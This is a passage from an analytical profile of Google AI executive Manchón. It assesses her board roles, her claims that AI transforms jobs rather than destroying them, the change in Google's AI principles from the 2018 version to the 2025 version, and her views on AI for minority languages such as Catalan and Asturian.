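The Junta de Andalucía also says she has a prominent role in Latinas in Tech, which it describes as a group that promotes the professional work of women of Latin American and Iberian origin. The Junta did not say whether she holds an office in the group or takes part as a speaker or member. AS/COA calls her an active investor, lecturer and mentor.

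Her company posts are the hardest to assess. 4YFN's biography lists her on the "Board of Directors and/or Board of Advisors" of several public and private companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and venture capital firms, without naming them. A company director votes on major decisions, such as appointing a chief executive, and has legal duties to the company, while an adviser may only take an occasional call from the founders. If she is a director of a company listed in the United States, its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission will show when she joined and how much it pays her.

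### Jobs

Manchón set out her views on jobs in an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, published in its English edition. The excerpt in Briefly includes the headline, the introduction, one of her answers and a summary, but not the publication date. The summary refers to scientists calling for United Nations "red lines", or absolute limits on the uses and behaviour of AI. A large group of scientists and public figures launched such an appeal at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, so the interview probably took place after that.

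The headline quotes her as saying that "in every industrial revolution, jobs are transformed, not destroyed", and that this time it is happening much faster. The first part is broadly right about total employment in the long run, since industrial countries have far more jobs today than they had before the steam engine, but it is wrong about particular trades. Power looms destroyed the work of handloom weavers, and the factories that later employed more people did little for older weavers.

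The speed she describes makes this problem worse. When a trade declines over forty years, most of its workers can retire and their children can learn something else. If the same change takes five years, people have to retrain in mid-career, while they still have rent to pay. Manchón's second point is therefore a reason to doubt that her first will comfort the workers affected, even if the number of jobs eventually recovers.

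In 2026, some experts agreed with her and others were uncertain. Juan Gabriel Rodríguez, an economist at the Complutense University of Madrid, was uncertain in the "la Caixa" Foundation's interview *We don’t know whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates* (2026), but he said that society must prepare for it anyway.

El País returned to the subject that October in *The AI labor apocalypse is on hold (for now)* (Pérez, 2026). The experts it cited expected AI to change the nature of work more than the number of jobs, which supports Manchón's view. They also warned of growing inequality, with huge salaries at the top and miserable wages at the bottom. Her formula leaves out this inequality. A translator who used to write whole texts and now corrects a machine's drafts for half the fee still has a job, and would count as a case of transformation. However, these are forecasts, and a count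 of jobs lost and gained would be a better test.

Pérez also quoted the sociologist and former Spanish minister Manuel Castells, who considers fear of AI legitimate but finds it suspicious that AI companies spread it in their stock market filings. He said that scaring people is one way to make a fortune. Companies can also profit from reassurance, since workers and governments are less likely to resist a technology if they expect it to preserve jobs. Manchón works for a company that sells AI, so her optimism needs the same scrutiny as her competitors' warnings.

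Her view is close to that of James Manyika, the Google senior vice president who oversees research. *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports an interview in which Manyika rejected forecasts of mass job losses and said that most roles would change rather than disappear. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has been less reassuring. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought no job was safe, including his own, and that people would have to adapt. He told the BBC that "we will have to work through societal disruption". The two positions are compatible, since a job can change so much that its holder can no longer do it, but Pichai puts more weight on the disruption.

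### Safety and Google's AI principles

Only Briefly's summary of the El País interview attributes to Manchón the idea that safety should come before speed, so the wording may not be hers. The summary uses the word "security", probably because the Spanish word *seguridad* covers both security and safety. It also adds the condition that developers should stay competitive. These aims can conflict, because a company that delays a product for another month of tests may lose customers to a rival that is about to release a similar one. The summary does not explain which aim should take priority in that case.

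Kanchwala reports a similar statement from Manyika, who said that AI's capabilities should not advance faster than the management of its risks. He also argued that AI is too important not to regulate, and that industry, government and society should all help oversee it. Regulation is one answer to competition, because a rule that binds every company removes some of the advantage of skipping tests. According to Briefly's summary, the calls for UN red lines "deserve attention", which is well short of an endorsement.

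In the answer that Briefly quotes in full, Manchón says that Google has always been a pioneer in this area and was "the first to launch the principles for the development of artificial intelligence". Taken literally, her claim is wrong. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Researchers and entrepreneurs had already agreed on the Asilomar principles at a conference in California in January 2017, IBM published its own principles that month, and Microsoft followed in January 2018. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that Google was among the first large technology companies to publish a list of AI applications it would not build.

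That list is no longer part of the principles. The 2018 text had seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of application that Google promised not to pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything that contravenes international law and human rights

In February 2025 Google replaced the text with a shorter one built around three themes: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration. The new version still refers to international law and human rights but has no separate list of prohibited uses.

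Manchón told El País that the principles define the framework for "development, innovation, and collaboration" very well. Her three words match the themes of the 2025 version, which was almost certainly in force when she spoke. So she was claiming credit for Google's early start in 2018 while praising a version that had dropped that year's most specific commitments. The change also matters to the debate about red lines, because an outsider can check whether a company has crossed a self-imposed red line such as a ban on weapons work, but it is much harder to show that a company has failed to develop a product responsibly.

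The interview also touched on the habit of treating AI as human, which Briefly's summary describes as a natural tendency of the mind that can be beneficial but raises ethical questions. Manchón's group in Seville relied on the benefits when it gave MIMUS a face and let users choose its name. The ethical questions are more pressing for a program that can talk about anything, because a lonely user may confide in it or treat its advice as a friend's.

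### Minority languages

Manchón made her most technical public argument in an interview that Ara published on 19 April 2025. She said that existing translation models can help languages with little written text. Much of what such a model has learned from other languages carries over, such as how to track who did what to whom in a long sentence, so it mainly has to learn the new language's words and forms. This usually helps most when the languages are related. Training on Spanish helps a model much more with Asturian, which is closely related to Spanish, than with Basque, which is not.

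Her interviewer brought up Catalan, one of the languages users most often requested for voice assistants. Amazon had given no date for Alexa to speak it. Catalan has around ten million speakers and plenty of written text, so a shortage of data hardly explains the delay. Manchón said that Google adds languages as fast as it can, but in line with "market and product priorities", and she assumed that Amazon did something similar. She added that people naturally see their own language as a priority, but a company with a global market may not.

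The technique makes each new language cheaper to add, but a company will still start with the languages that bring in the most customers, which limits what the technique can do for small languages. Manchón replied that nobody has to wait for the companies, because any university, researcher or public body can use free models and other available resources to build a model for the language it cares about.

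That works well for a translation website or a tool for schools, if someone pays for the computing and finds speakers to check the results. It does less for voice assistants, because a Catalan university could train an excellent speech model, but Amazon would still have to decide whether to put it in Alexa.
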